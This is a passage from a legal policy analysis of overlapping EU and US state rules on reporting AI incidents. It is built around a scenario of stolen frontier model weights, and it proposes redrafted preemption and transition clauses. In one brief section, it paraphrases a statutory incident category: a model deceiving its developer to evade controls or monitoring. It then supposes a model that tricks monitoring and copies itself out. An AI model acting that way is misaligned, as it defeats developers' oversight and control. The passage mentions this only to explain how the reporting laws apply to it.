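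The chapter's glossary says that where the chapter uses a term defined in Article 3 of the AI Act, the Act's definition prevails over any competing reading. "Serious incident" is such a term, so a signatory could claim that the five-day deadline covers only thefts that meet the Act's narrower definition. That reading would give the express mention of stolen weights little effect, and the developer would be unwise to rely on it. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, compares this with breach reports under the GDPR, which don't automatically lead to sanctions.

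Meta, which refused to sign the code, would have no fixed number of days for the same report.

### Why the American clocks don't start

None of the three state laws requires the developer to report this theft. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (AGORA's database copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words.

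The laws list three other kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last doesn't require harm. So if the model had tricked the company's monitoring and copied itself out, the developer would probably have to report it to all three states, but it doesn't have to report a spy's theft of the same file.

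The 24-hour duty has the same weakness. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it "results in" somebody being hurt. Suppose the developer learns on Tuesday that the thieves want the model's help in making a nerve agent. The state laws, read literally, still don't require the developer to notify anyone. Under SB 53, courts should interpret the law liberally, which might help, but they would have to read "results in" as "could result in".

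Legislators chose this wording. New York's original text listed theft of model weights as a safety incident, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* adds that the event had to suggest that the model could cause, or had caused, critical harm. The nerve-agent case would have met that test easily. New York then replaced the text with California's definition. California had added the injury condition to that definition by amendment, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

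SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also covers a theft causing only property loss. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but the developer still has no duty to report such a theft. An engineer responsible for the risk of stolen weights can tell California's Attorney General if she reasonably believes the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

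Suppose the thieves use the model three weeks later to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. Because the theft has resulted in a death, every state's reporting period begins, though not at the same moment. In New York and Illinois, the developer has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, it has fifteen days from discovery. The EU code allows ten days for the death, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital. New York and Illinois would therefore normally learn of the death before the AI Office does, although the developer did not have to report the theft to either state.

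California's statute requires every frontier developer to report, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the duty as one for large developers. Only large developers face the civil penalty for failing to report, which is up to $1 million. New York and Illinois also require all frontier developers to report but penalize only large ones, with penalties of up to $3 million for later violations. A company with a very capable model and little revenue must therefore report, but can't be fined under these provisions if it doesn't.

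### The clauses between the duties

Six laws impose these duties, which makes fifteen pairs. Three pairs are within the EU:

- **AI Act and GDPR.** The savings clause in Article 2(7) of the AI Act keeps both reports in place.
- **NIS2 and GDPR.** A savings clause in NIS2's preamble does the same. An article of NIS2 also stops a cybersecurity authority from fining a company for conduct that a data protection authority has already fined.
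- **NIS2 and AI Act.** NIS2 has an equivalence clause, under which it gives way to sector-specific EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. Cybersecurity authorities must have immediate access to the reports under the other law, however, and the AI Act doesn't give them that. Both duties therefore apply.

For some high-risk systems, Article 73 of the AI Act limits a provider's reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights if the provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. Article 55, which covers the most capable models, has no such equivalence clause.

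Each of the three state laws has a savings clause that makes its duties cumulative with those under other law. No state accepts a report made to another state in place of its own. Only the 24-hour disclosure comes close to a shared report. It can go to any appropriate authority with jurisdiction, so one call to the FBI could probably satisfy that requirement in all three states.

Each of the remaining nine pairs consists of an EU law and a state law. The states' savings clauses refer to "other law" without limiting it to American law, while the EU laws don't mention state law. The states' equivalence clauses accept only federal standards, so a report to the AI Office never satisfies California's reporting requirement, even though the EU's five-day deadline is much stricter than California's fifteen-day one.

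New York and Illinois also have stricter equivalence clauses than California. A developer that follows a designated federal standard must send New York a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it includes independent audits, and then treats compliance with it as compliance with the whole Illinois Act. The June federal draft would fit California's clause best, because its deadlines match California's. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of an incident doesn't require actual harm, so the theft itself would probably be reportable.

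In January 2027, the developer has to write to three European authorities and 40,000 users about one break-in. Much of the content is the same, such as when the theft happened and what the company has done about it. The duplication takes the security team away from more urgent work, but a company of this size can manage it. The gap in American reporting rules is more serious. California's emergency office has no right to a report about stolen weights from a company in its own state, and might learn of the theft from a European user the company has notified.

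### What each authority may pass on

The confidentiality rules differ widely. The GDPR requires the developer's letter to users to say plainly what happened to their data, while all three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Under the code, the AI Office will treat reports according to the confidentiality article of the AI Act. If police want the breach kept quiet while they trace the thieves, the GDPR's preamble allows for a delay in sending the letters, but the developer can't keep the breach from users indefinitely.

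The authorities don't automatically inform each other. California and Illinois may pass incident reports to their own legislatures, governors and state agencies, and to the federal government. New York may send them to "other governmental entities", which might include the AI Office. Each regulator therefore mostly knows only what the developer chose to report to it.

A developer's reporting duties could also differ by state if it has a federal contract, because SB 53 has an exception for such contracts but New York's and Illinois's laws do not. After an injury, a developer whose defence contract forbids disclosure might have to breach either the contract or New York or Illinois law, unless a court held that federal law displaced the state duty.

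### If the theft comes before release

Suppose instead that the intruders took only the weights of a model due for release in March. The developer would no longer have to write to users. The GDPR may still apply, because the European Data Protection Board considers that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. If someone could extract people's details from the weights, their theft could be a data breach.

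The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so a signatory has promised to report a theft that other companies may not have to report. A reluctant signatory could again cite the glossary's precedence rule to dispute this, because the Act also defines "general-purpose AI model". NIS2 is more dependable here because a cloud provider must report stolen trade secrets whether or not it has released the model.

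State law doesn't depend on release either, but it does depend on computing power. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but its model becomes a frontier model only once training has used more than 10^26 operations. If thieves steal a copy of a partly trained model before it passes that threshold and someone is later hurt, the developer can argue that the stolen copy wasn't a frontier model.

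### If only staff use the model

A company might use its strongest model only for its own research. The AI Act's preamble gives grounds both for exempting such a model and for covering it. It excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

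The state laws are clearer because they expressly cover internal use. Large developers must send each state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set the alternative schedule, while New York and Illinois must agree to it. A summary might mention the theft, but only if the company's assessment dealt with it, and possibly months later.

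The developer's own promises may matter more. Its published safety framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights, and California and New York can penalise the developer for not following the framework, as can Illinois from 2028. None of the three laws requires the developer to promise to notify the authorities of any theft of weights, but if its framework does promise this, it must notify them even if nobody is hurt.

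The widest gap concerns a Californian laboratory that has trained a frontier model but sells nothing yet, has no European users and hasn't signed the code. If a foreign intelligence service copied its weights, the laboratory would probably have no duty under any of the six laws to tell anyone. It might well call the FBI as the victim of a crime, but it would also have a reason to stay quiet, because the news could alarm its investors.

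### The EU's single entry point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, which the EU's legislators were still considering in late October 2026. A company would file once through a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the portal would pass the information to the right authorities. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, the GDPR and the EU's laws on financial resilience, electronic identification and critical infrastructure. It allows about eighteen months to build the portal, so companies are unlikely to use it before the second half of 2028.

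The portal would let the developer in the example combine its NIS2 and GDPR filings. The developer would still have to report separately to the AI Office, because the proposal leaves out the AI Act. Each law would also keep its own test and deadline, so the portal would not work as an equivalence clause. The proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high. The theft of the conversations would probably still have to be reported, but a less sensitive leak that must be reported to the Irish authority today might not.

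## Which drafting choices reduce gaps and arbitrage?

In the stolen-weights example, the developer had to report one break-in to three European authorities but did not have to report it to any American state. A drafter could cut the European paperwork by letting one law replace another. But if the replacement law took effect late or covered less than the law it replaced, Europe would have a gap like the American one.

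Courts, tribunals and investigators have dealt with undefined conflicts, vague savings clauses, ceilings on state law, late replacement rules, lenient supervisors and relocations that existed only on paper, so the advice below on these topics draws on documented cases. The advice on equivalence, shared reports, the boundary of preemption and expiry dates rests mostly on reasoning. Even a documented failure rarely proves that other wording would have worked. The clearest exception is the denial-of-benefits clause, which a tribunal enforced against the mining company Pac Rim.

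### Is overlap waste or insurance?

Critics of overlapping AI laws complain that companies have to repeat work and that nobody is responsible for the result. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in the findings of his draft federal statute that state rules on model design and training fragment safety practices and burden start-ups. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, doubts that states are really experimenting when they pass AI laws, because an experiment needs a hypothesis, data and an end date.

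Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that federal floors leave more ways to correct a regulatory failure than federal ceilings do. If Congress sets a floor too low, a state legislature or a jury can still demand more of a company. If it sets a ceiling at the same level, only the federal government can correct the mistake, and lobbyists may already have won it over. A floor therefore protects against federal rules that are too lax, but not against rules that are too strict, because states can't relax them.

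Buzbee (2009) accepts that floors often leave companies with several lawmakers and overlapping duties, but notes that ceilings have been far less common in federal law. A broad ceiling on state AI law would therefore be unusual, though this history doesn't prove that floors are better.

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, a 2012 Harvard Law Review article, Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi recommend coordinating federal agencies with overlapping powers rather than merging them. Congress often creates such overlaps and seldom removes them. Freeman and Rossi would have the agencies consult each other, sign agreements and write joint rules. One of their examples is the joint car standard issued by the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates emissions, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates fuel economy. With a joint standard, manufacturers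 could design one fleet that satisfied both agencies.

Scholars of AI law have reopened the argument. Rubenstein's *Federalism & Algorithms* maps the different state and federal approaches and leaves open whether the patchwork is desirable. Bullock worries that a broad ceiling would lock in a framework written for the models of 2026, because Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do. This is a strong point because AI systems change every few months. He still wants a federal regime, but with narrow preemption.

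Overlapping laws do create wasted work, as critics say, but they allow forum shopping mainly where a company can pick one regime and drop the others. Countrywide could change supervisors by changing its bank charter, because each charter came with its own supervisor. A developer that owes duties to both California and a federal agency can't escape one by choosing the other. Cumulative duties can still let a claimant choose where to sue, as Ireland did over Sellafield. For a drafter worried about arbitrage, it is safer to keep duties cumulative and simplify how companies perform them.

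### Conflict, savings and priority

A clause that applies "in case of conflict" should define "conflict". A drafter could write, "Two duties conflict only if a company that stays on the market cannot comply with both, even after applying for any permission available." The EU's consumer directive did not define it, and Italy's courts needed the CJEU, which ruled in *Wind Tre*, six years after the fines, that a mere difference between rules was not enough.

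The sample clause's wording on permission reverses a position of the US Supreme Court. Adkins and colleagues report that the Court has found that a company could not comply with both state and federal law even where it could have asked the federal government to allow it. Under the sample clause, the company would have to ask before claiming that compliance was impossible.

A narrow definition of conflict leaves more of companies' duties in force, but it can also defeat a freedom that legislators meant to protect. If they want researchers to be free to publish model weights, they should state that freedom explicitly and bar other laws from restricting it.

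Savings clauses are a good default between laws with different purposes, but drafters should add a specific rule for each clash they can foresee. For example, they could write, "This Act does not affect the Privacy Act. Where section 8 requires a bias test that needs data the Privacy Act restricts, section 9 sets the conditions for using that data." The AI Act does roughly this for bias testing in Article 4a. The tuna convention had only a general savings clause, which failed to keep the law of the sea procedure open to Australia and New Zealand.

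Specific rules take time to write, and drafters will miss some clashes. Bitkom's members would presumably say that companies would still have to read two laws side by side. A general ranking like the Data Act's is quicker to apply, but it overrides the lower-ranked law even where a compromise was possible.

### Floors and ceilings

ChangeLab Solutions, an American public-health law organisation, quotes a federal regulation under which states "may develop water quality standards more stringent than required by this regulation". An AI statute could use similar words, but because of *Geier* it would also need a sentence such as "No regulation under this Act sets a maximum for state law unless it expressly provides for one." Otherwise a developer could argue that stricter state rules frustrate the federal plan.

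The best evidence for federal floors, which let states set stricter rules, comes from the mortgage boom. Federal preemption of state laws on predatory loans probably made lending riskier where national banks had a large presence. But much of the subprime lending came from companies that states could still regulate, so a floor helps only if some state adopts stricter rules.

A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, burdens model development more than model use, because a developer can't make a different model for each state. A federal ceiling on development rules is defensible once federal duties are in force, especially if one state can get a waiver to set stricter rules, as the Clean Air Act allows for cars. For uses such as chatbots in schools or software that screens job applicants, a floor is the better choice.

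### Equivalence and late replacements

An equivalence clause should say who decides whether another law is equivalent and what test they must apply, for example: "The regulator may accept compliance with another law in place of a duty under this Act if it publishes a finding that the other law protects the same people from the same harm at least as well. The original duty applies until the finding takes effect, and again if the other law is weakened." If the clause doesn't say who decides, companies can decide for themselves that they already comply. The last sentence is needed because a duty could otherwise stay suspended after the other law had been weakened, which is a risk for medical devices under the AI Act.

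This recommendation rests on reasoning, because the AI laws' equivalence clauses are too new to have much of a record. Comparing laws line by line takes a regulator time and staff. A regulator friendly to industry could also find equivalence too readily, so the finding should be public and open to challenge in court.

The timing of a replacement matters as much as its content. One sentence can set it: "The old duty ends on the day the new duty begins to apply." The General Court found that the Commission had unlawfully delayed rules on hormone-disrupting chemicals, which shows that a legal deadline doesn't guarantee rules on time. The case doesn't show how well a fallback would have worked, so that part of the recommendation rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

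The clause would require companies to prepare for an old rule that might apply for only a few months, and they may object to that. But it also gives companies that prefer the new rules a reason to help the regulator finish them. If the old duty stopped before the new rules were ready, every month of delay would save the industry money.

### Where should the boundary of preemption lie?

A federal law can reserve for federal regulation either an activity, such as developing models, or a risk, such as catastrophic misuse. Ball's draft takes the first approach. It would give developers uniform national duties and let states keep their general laws and their power over how people use AI. Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft does the same.

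An activity boundary is hard to apply when a state law covers a company that both trains models and sells products. Colorado's SB 189 regulates software that helps make important decisions about people. Bullock considers it almost certain that section 121 would displace the law. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* replies that most of the developers SB 189 regulates build decision tools on models that somebody else trained. They disagree about how the same few words apply to an existing law, even before any company has hired a lawyer to argue about them.

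The draft's inconsistent wording adds to the doubt. Its statement of purpose refers to state rules "specifically targeting" model development, while the operative clause covers laws "specifically regulating" it. Using "targeting" in both places would favour the narrow reading, because a law can regulate an activity through its effects without being aimed at it.

Section 121's sponsors have since tried a boundary based mainly on risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would limit state duties on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reports. According to Whitford's *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (2026), the bill responds to critics who found the earlier preemption too broad. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July.

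The narrower boundary is still imprecise. The first two subjects are tied to catastrophic risk, but the third covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" in general. Suppose a state required developers to report cases in which a medical chatbot gave an adult patient dangerous advice. The bill protects state laws on harm to minors and on hospitals' use of AI, but apparently not this duty on developers. The incident clause therefore supports the objection by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the drafting could reach state laws on patient and consumer safety.

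The bill also bars only "new substantive obligations" but doesn't define "new". California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, and a developer could respond that any duty missing from federal law is.

On balance, a risk boundary is safer if every item on the list refers to the same defined risk, as in "No state may require a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk." However, states could still regulate training for other reasons, such as discrimination, and developers might face several such laws. No court has yet tested either boundary for AI. *National Meat* shows only that judges will look past a state law's label when the federal ceiling is broad.

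### Enforcers and reports

A single enforcer gives companies consistent answers, but having several protects the public if one of them is weak. A statute could compromise by saying, "A state may enforce this Act. A federal case pauses a state case over the same violation for at most one year, and a court setting a penalty must count what the company has already paid." The best argument for letting states enforce the Act is Countrywide, which wanted a supervisor it thought less intrusive. The WhatsApp case also supports having more than one enforcer, because other European authorities pushed Ireland to raise WhatsApp's fine.

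The last part of the clause addresses the complaint about double punishment, which *bpost* permits only within limits. The Great American AI Act draft would require state attorneys general to notify the federal Attorney General before they sue, where feasible, and would let the federal government join the case and appeal. Those steps would help state and federal enforcers avoid contradictory arguments. The draft also adds an open-ended pause, which is harder to justify because a slow federal case could hold up every state. Enforcers will still sometimes interpret the same words differently, and a company may have to wait for an appeal court to settle the meaning.

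Sharing reports is easier than sharing enforcement. A clause could read, "A developer may file one report through the common portal. Filing satisfies every listed law if the report contains what that law requires and meets its deadline." This would spare companies like the German insurers that report one incident twice to the same regulator. It would not help with the stolen weights in California, because the definition there leaves out the theft. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident includes stolen weights whether or not anyone is hurt, so the Act would close that gap if its reporting duty took effect.

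A reporting portal also has to exist before the duty to use it begins. Under the June text from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, developers must report through a federal portal that the government has 180 days to build, and the text provides no other route for ordinary incidents. The drafter should add: "Until the portal opens, a developer may report by any secure means." Drafters should also check who receives the reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office has developers send urgent reports to the federal AI centre within 24 hours, but the draft itself sends them to a law enforcement agency.

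Security experts may dislike a portal that holds details of every developer's weaknesses. The June draft would limit access to staff who need the information. This is sensible, but limiting access gets harder as more authorities join. No shared portal for AI incidents has been documented yet, so its benefits are still theoretical.

### Relocation and shell companies

A law may need three kinds of term, each addressing a different kind of avoidance. The first stops a company from moving a case: "A change of establishment after an investigation opens does not transfer the case unless both authorities agree." Banks face a similar rule under the Dodd-Frank Act. OpenAI's success in Rome shows what can happen without such a rule, whatever the company's motive was.

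A denial-of-benefits clause stops companies from using an empty office to qualify for the lead-authority rule: "A company may rely on the lead-authority rule only if it has substantial operations in that country." El Salvador defeated Pac Rim's treaty claim with such a clause. But a frontier developer can afford a real office, so the clause would mostly catch small firms and companies that moved in a hurry. Drafters should pair it with a rule against restructuring once a dispute is foreseeable, like the one that ended Philip Morris's claim. Honest companies would then need to keep records of why they reorganised, and some would delay useful changes until an investigation ended.

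The third term stops a company from dividing itself to stay below a threshold. The FRONTIER Act rightly counts the revenue and spending of a developer "together with its affiliates", but it defines an affiliate by control through an intermediary. Read literally, that definition excludes a subsidiary the parent owns directly, so a company could stay below the threshold by using the simplest corporate structure. A court would probably reject that reading, but the drafter can avoid the argument by writing "directly or indirectly".

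The bill's provisions on emergency orders are drafted more carefully. Unless the order provides otherwise, an order against one model also covers later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs or weights, so a developer couldn't avoid it by renaming the model or training a close copy. This anti-avoidance term applies to the technology rather than the company. It would be worth copying, though it too is untested in practice.

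### Expiry and review

The Lawfare essay argues that laws without an expiry date tend to stay on the books. An expiry date would force legislators to review rules written for older models. But legislators can miss the date, as Congress did when it let a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapse on 30 September 2025. Congress revived the law only in November, and the Great American AI Act draft would extend it to 2035.

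The same draft would end its reporting duties, audits and preemption together after three years. If Congress did nothing, state laws still on the books would presumably become enforceable again, but the federal audits would stop. A better draft would let only the preemption expire: "The limit on state law ends after three years. The duties on developers continue until Congress repeals them." The FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws, by contrast, has no end date.

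Developers will object that they can't plan around a ceiling that may expire. Regular review would give them some warning. The June draft already requires the head of the federal AI centre to report every year, from 1 January 2028, on gaps in the centre's powers and on definitions that need updating. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise recommends revisiting the boundary between federal and state power over time. Nobody has yet seen an AI preemption clause expire, so this advice also rests on reasoning rather than experience.

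### The machinery transfer, redrafted

The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act moved machinery out of the Act's high-risk duties before the replacement rules existed. The following wording would keep the move but change its timing:

> 1. Until the delegated acts under the Machinery Regulation apply, this Regulation applies to high-risk AI in machinery as if machinery were still listed in Section A of Annex I.
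> 2. If those acts cover only some of the requirements they must reflect, the rest continue to apply under this Regulation. The requirements that the acts did cover apply again under this Regulation if a court annuls the acts or the Commission repeals them.
> 3. Articles 25(4) and 26(7) continue to apply to high-risk AI in machinery after the acts take effect.
> 4. A body approved to assess machinery may carry out assessments under paragraph 1 if it has the necessary competence in AI.

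Suppose the Commission finishes late and the acts apply only from 1 February 2029. Under the current text, the maker of a warehouse robot would have no EU duties specific to high-risk AI on training data, logs or human oversight for the six months after 2 August 2028. Under the redraft, it would have to meet the AI Act's duties for those months and follow the machinery rules afterwards. Most of its work to comply with the AI Act should carry over, because the acts must reflect the same requirements.

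The fallback could force a small manufacturer to delay a new robot while it waited for an assessment, if technical standards or competent testing bodies were also late. Paragraph 4 reduces that risk but can't create expertise that the testing bodies lack. The manufacturer would know by the spring of 2028 whether to prepare for the fallback, because the Commission has to adopt the acts months before they can apply.

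Moving a factory from Stuttgart to Shenzhen would not change a supplier's duties under either text, because the duties apply to products sold in the EU. Changing the product's label could be a more useful way to avoid them. For example, a supplier might sell a camera system that detects people near moving equipment, for use in both lifts and warehouse robots. Lifts are still in Section A. During a gap, the supplier could avoid the high-risk duties it would owe for lifts by marketing the system only for machinery, an advantage the redraft removes.

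Paragraph 3 keeps two duties that the transfer would otherwise remove. The robot's maker and the model's developer must have a written agreement, and the employer must inform workers. If the developer moved from Paris to Singapore, the robot's maker would still need the agreement to comply. Enforcing it against a reluctant developer abroad would be harder, but the maker could switch to a developer willing to sign.

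### Section 121, redrafted

Future of Privacy Forum finds that the June draft's duties on frontier developers closely track the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could therefore exchange each state duty for its federal counterpart, which is roughly what Bullock means by one-to-one preemption:

> (b) Once a federal duty under section 111 or 112 applies to a developer, no State may enforce a catastrophic-risk duty on the same subject against that developer. The subjects are safety frameworks, reports on models, incident reports and outside audits.
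>
> (c) A federal duty applies only when the developer can perform it. A reporting duty applies only when a working reporting channel exists, and an audit duty applies only when a licensed auditor has capacity to take the work.
>
> (d) State duties apply again if the federal duty expires or a court or agency suspends it.
>
> (e) Except for section 112(r), nothing in this Act or its regulations limits remedies under state common law.
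>
> (f) A developer includes every company that, directly or indirectly, controls it, is controlled by it or shares its controlling owner.

Paragraph (e) extends the original's protection for common-law claims from one section to the whole Act, except where the draft gives auditors immunity. This should make a defence based on *Geier* much harder.

The original section 121 ends states' power to require audits of model development as soon as Congress enacts the draft. If that happened on 1 January 2027 and the government licensed its first auditor in July 2028, no government could require an audit for eighteen months. Under the redraft, Illinois could enforce its own audit duty until the federal auditor was available. California's incident reporting would continue until the federal channel opened, which the draft requires by 30 June 2027.

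The delay is plausible. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the FRONTIER Act's audit market to take years to set up, while the bill would preempt state law immediately. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with federal rules. Supporters of a single national rulebook would still dislike the redraft, because a slow agency would leave companies under state law for longer. Companies would also have to track a separate changeover date for each duty.

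The redraft is less effective against a developer that relocates during the changeover. If a laboratory moved its internal research to Texas before the federal duties started, California would have little power over it. Paragraph (f) stops the laboratory from using a subsidiary with no revenue to avoid coverage, but it does not extend California's authority.

Congress could shorten the gap by starting the federal duty to report incidents on the day of enactment and allowing reports by any secure means until the official channel opened. The June draft's reporting duty covers internal use, so once it took effect, a laboratory could not avoid reporting incidents by moving from California to Texas. A laboratory that moved to London and served no Americans could still fall outside both versions, and its duties would then depend on British law.
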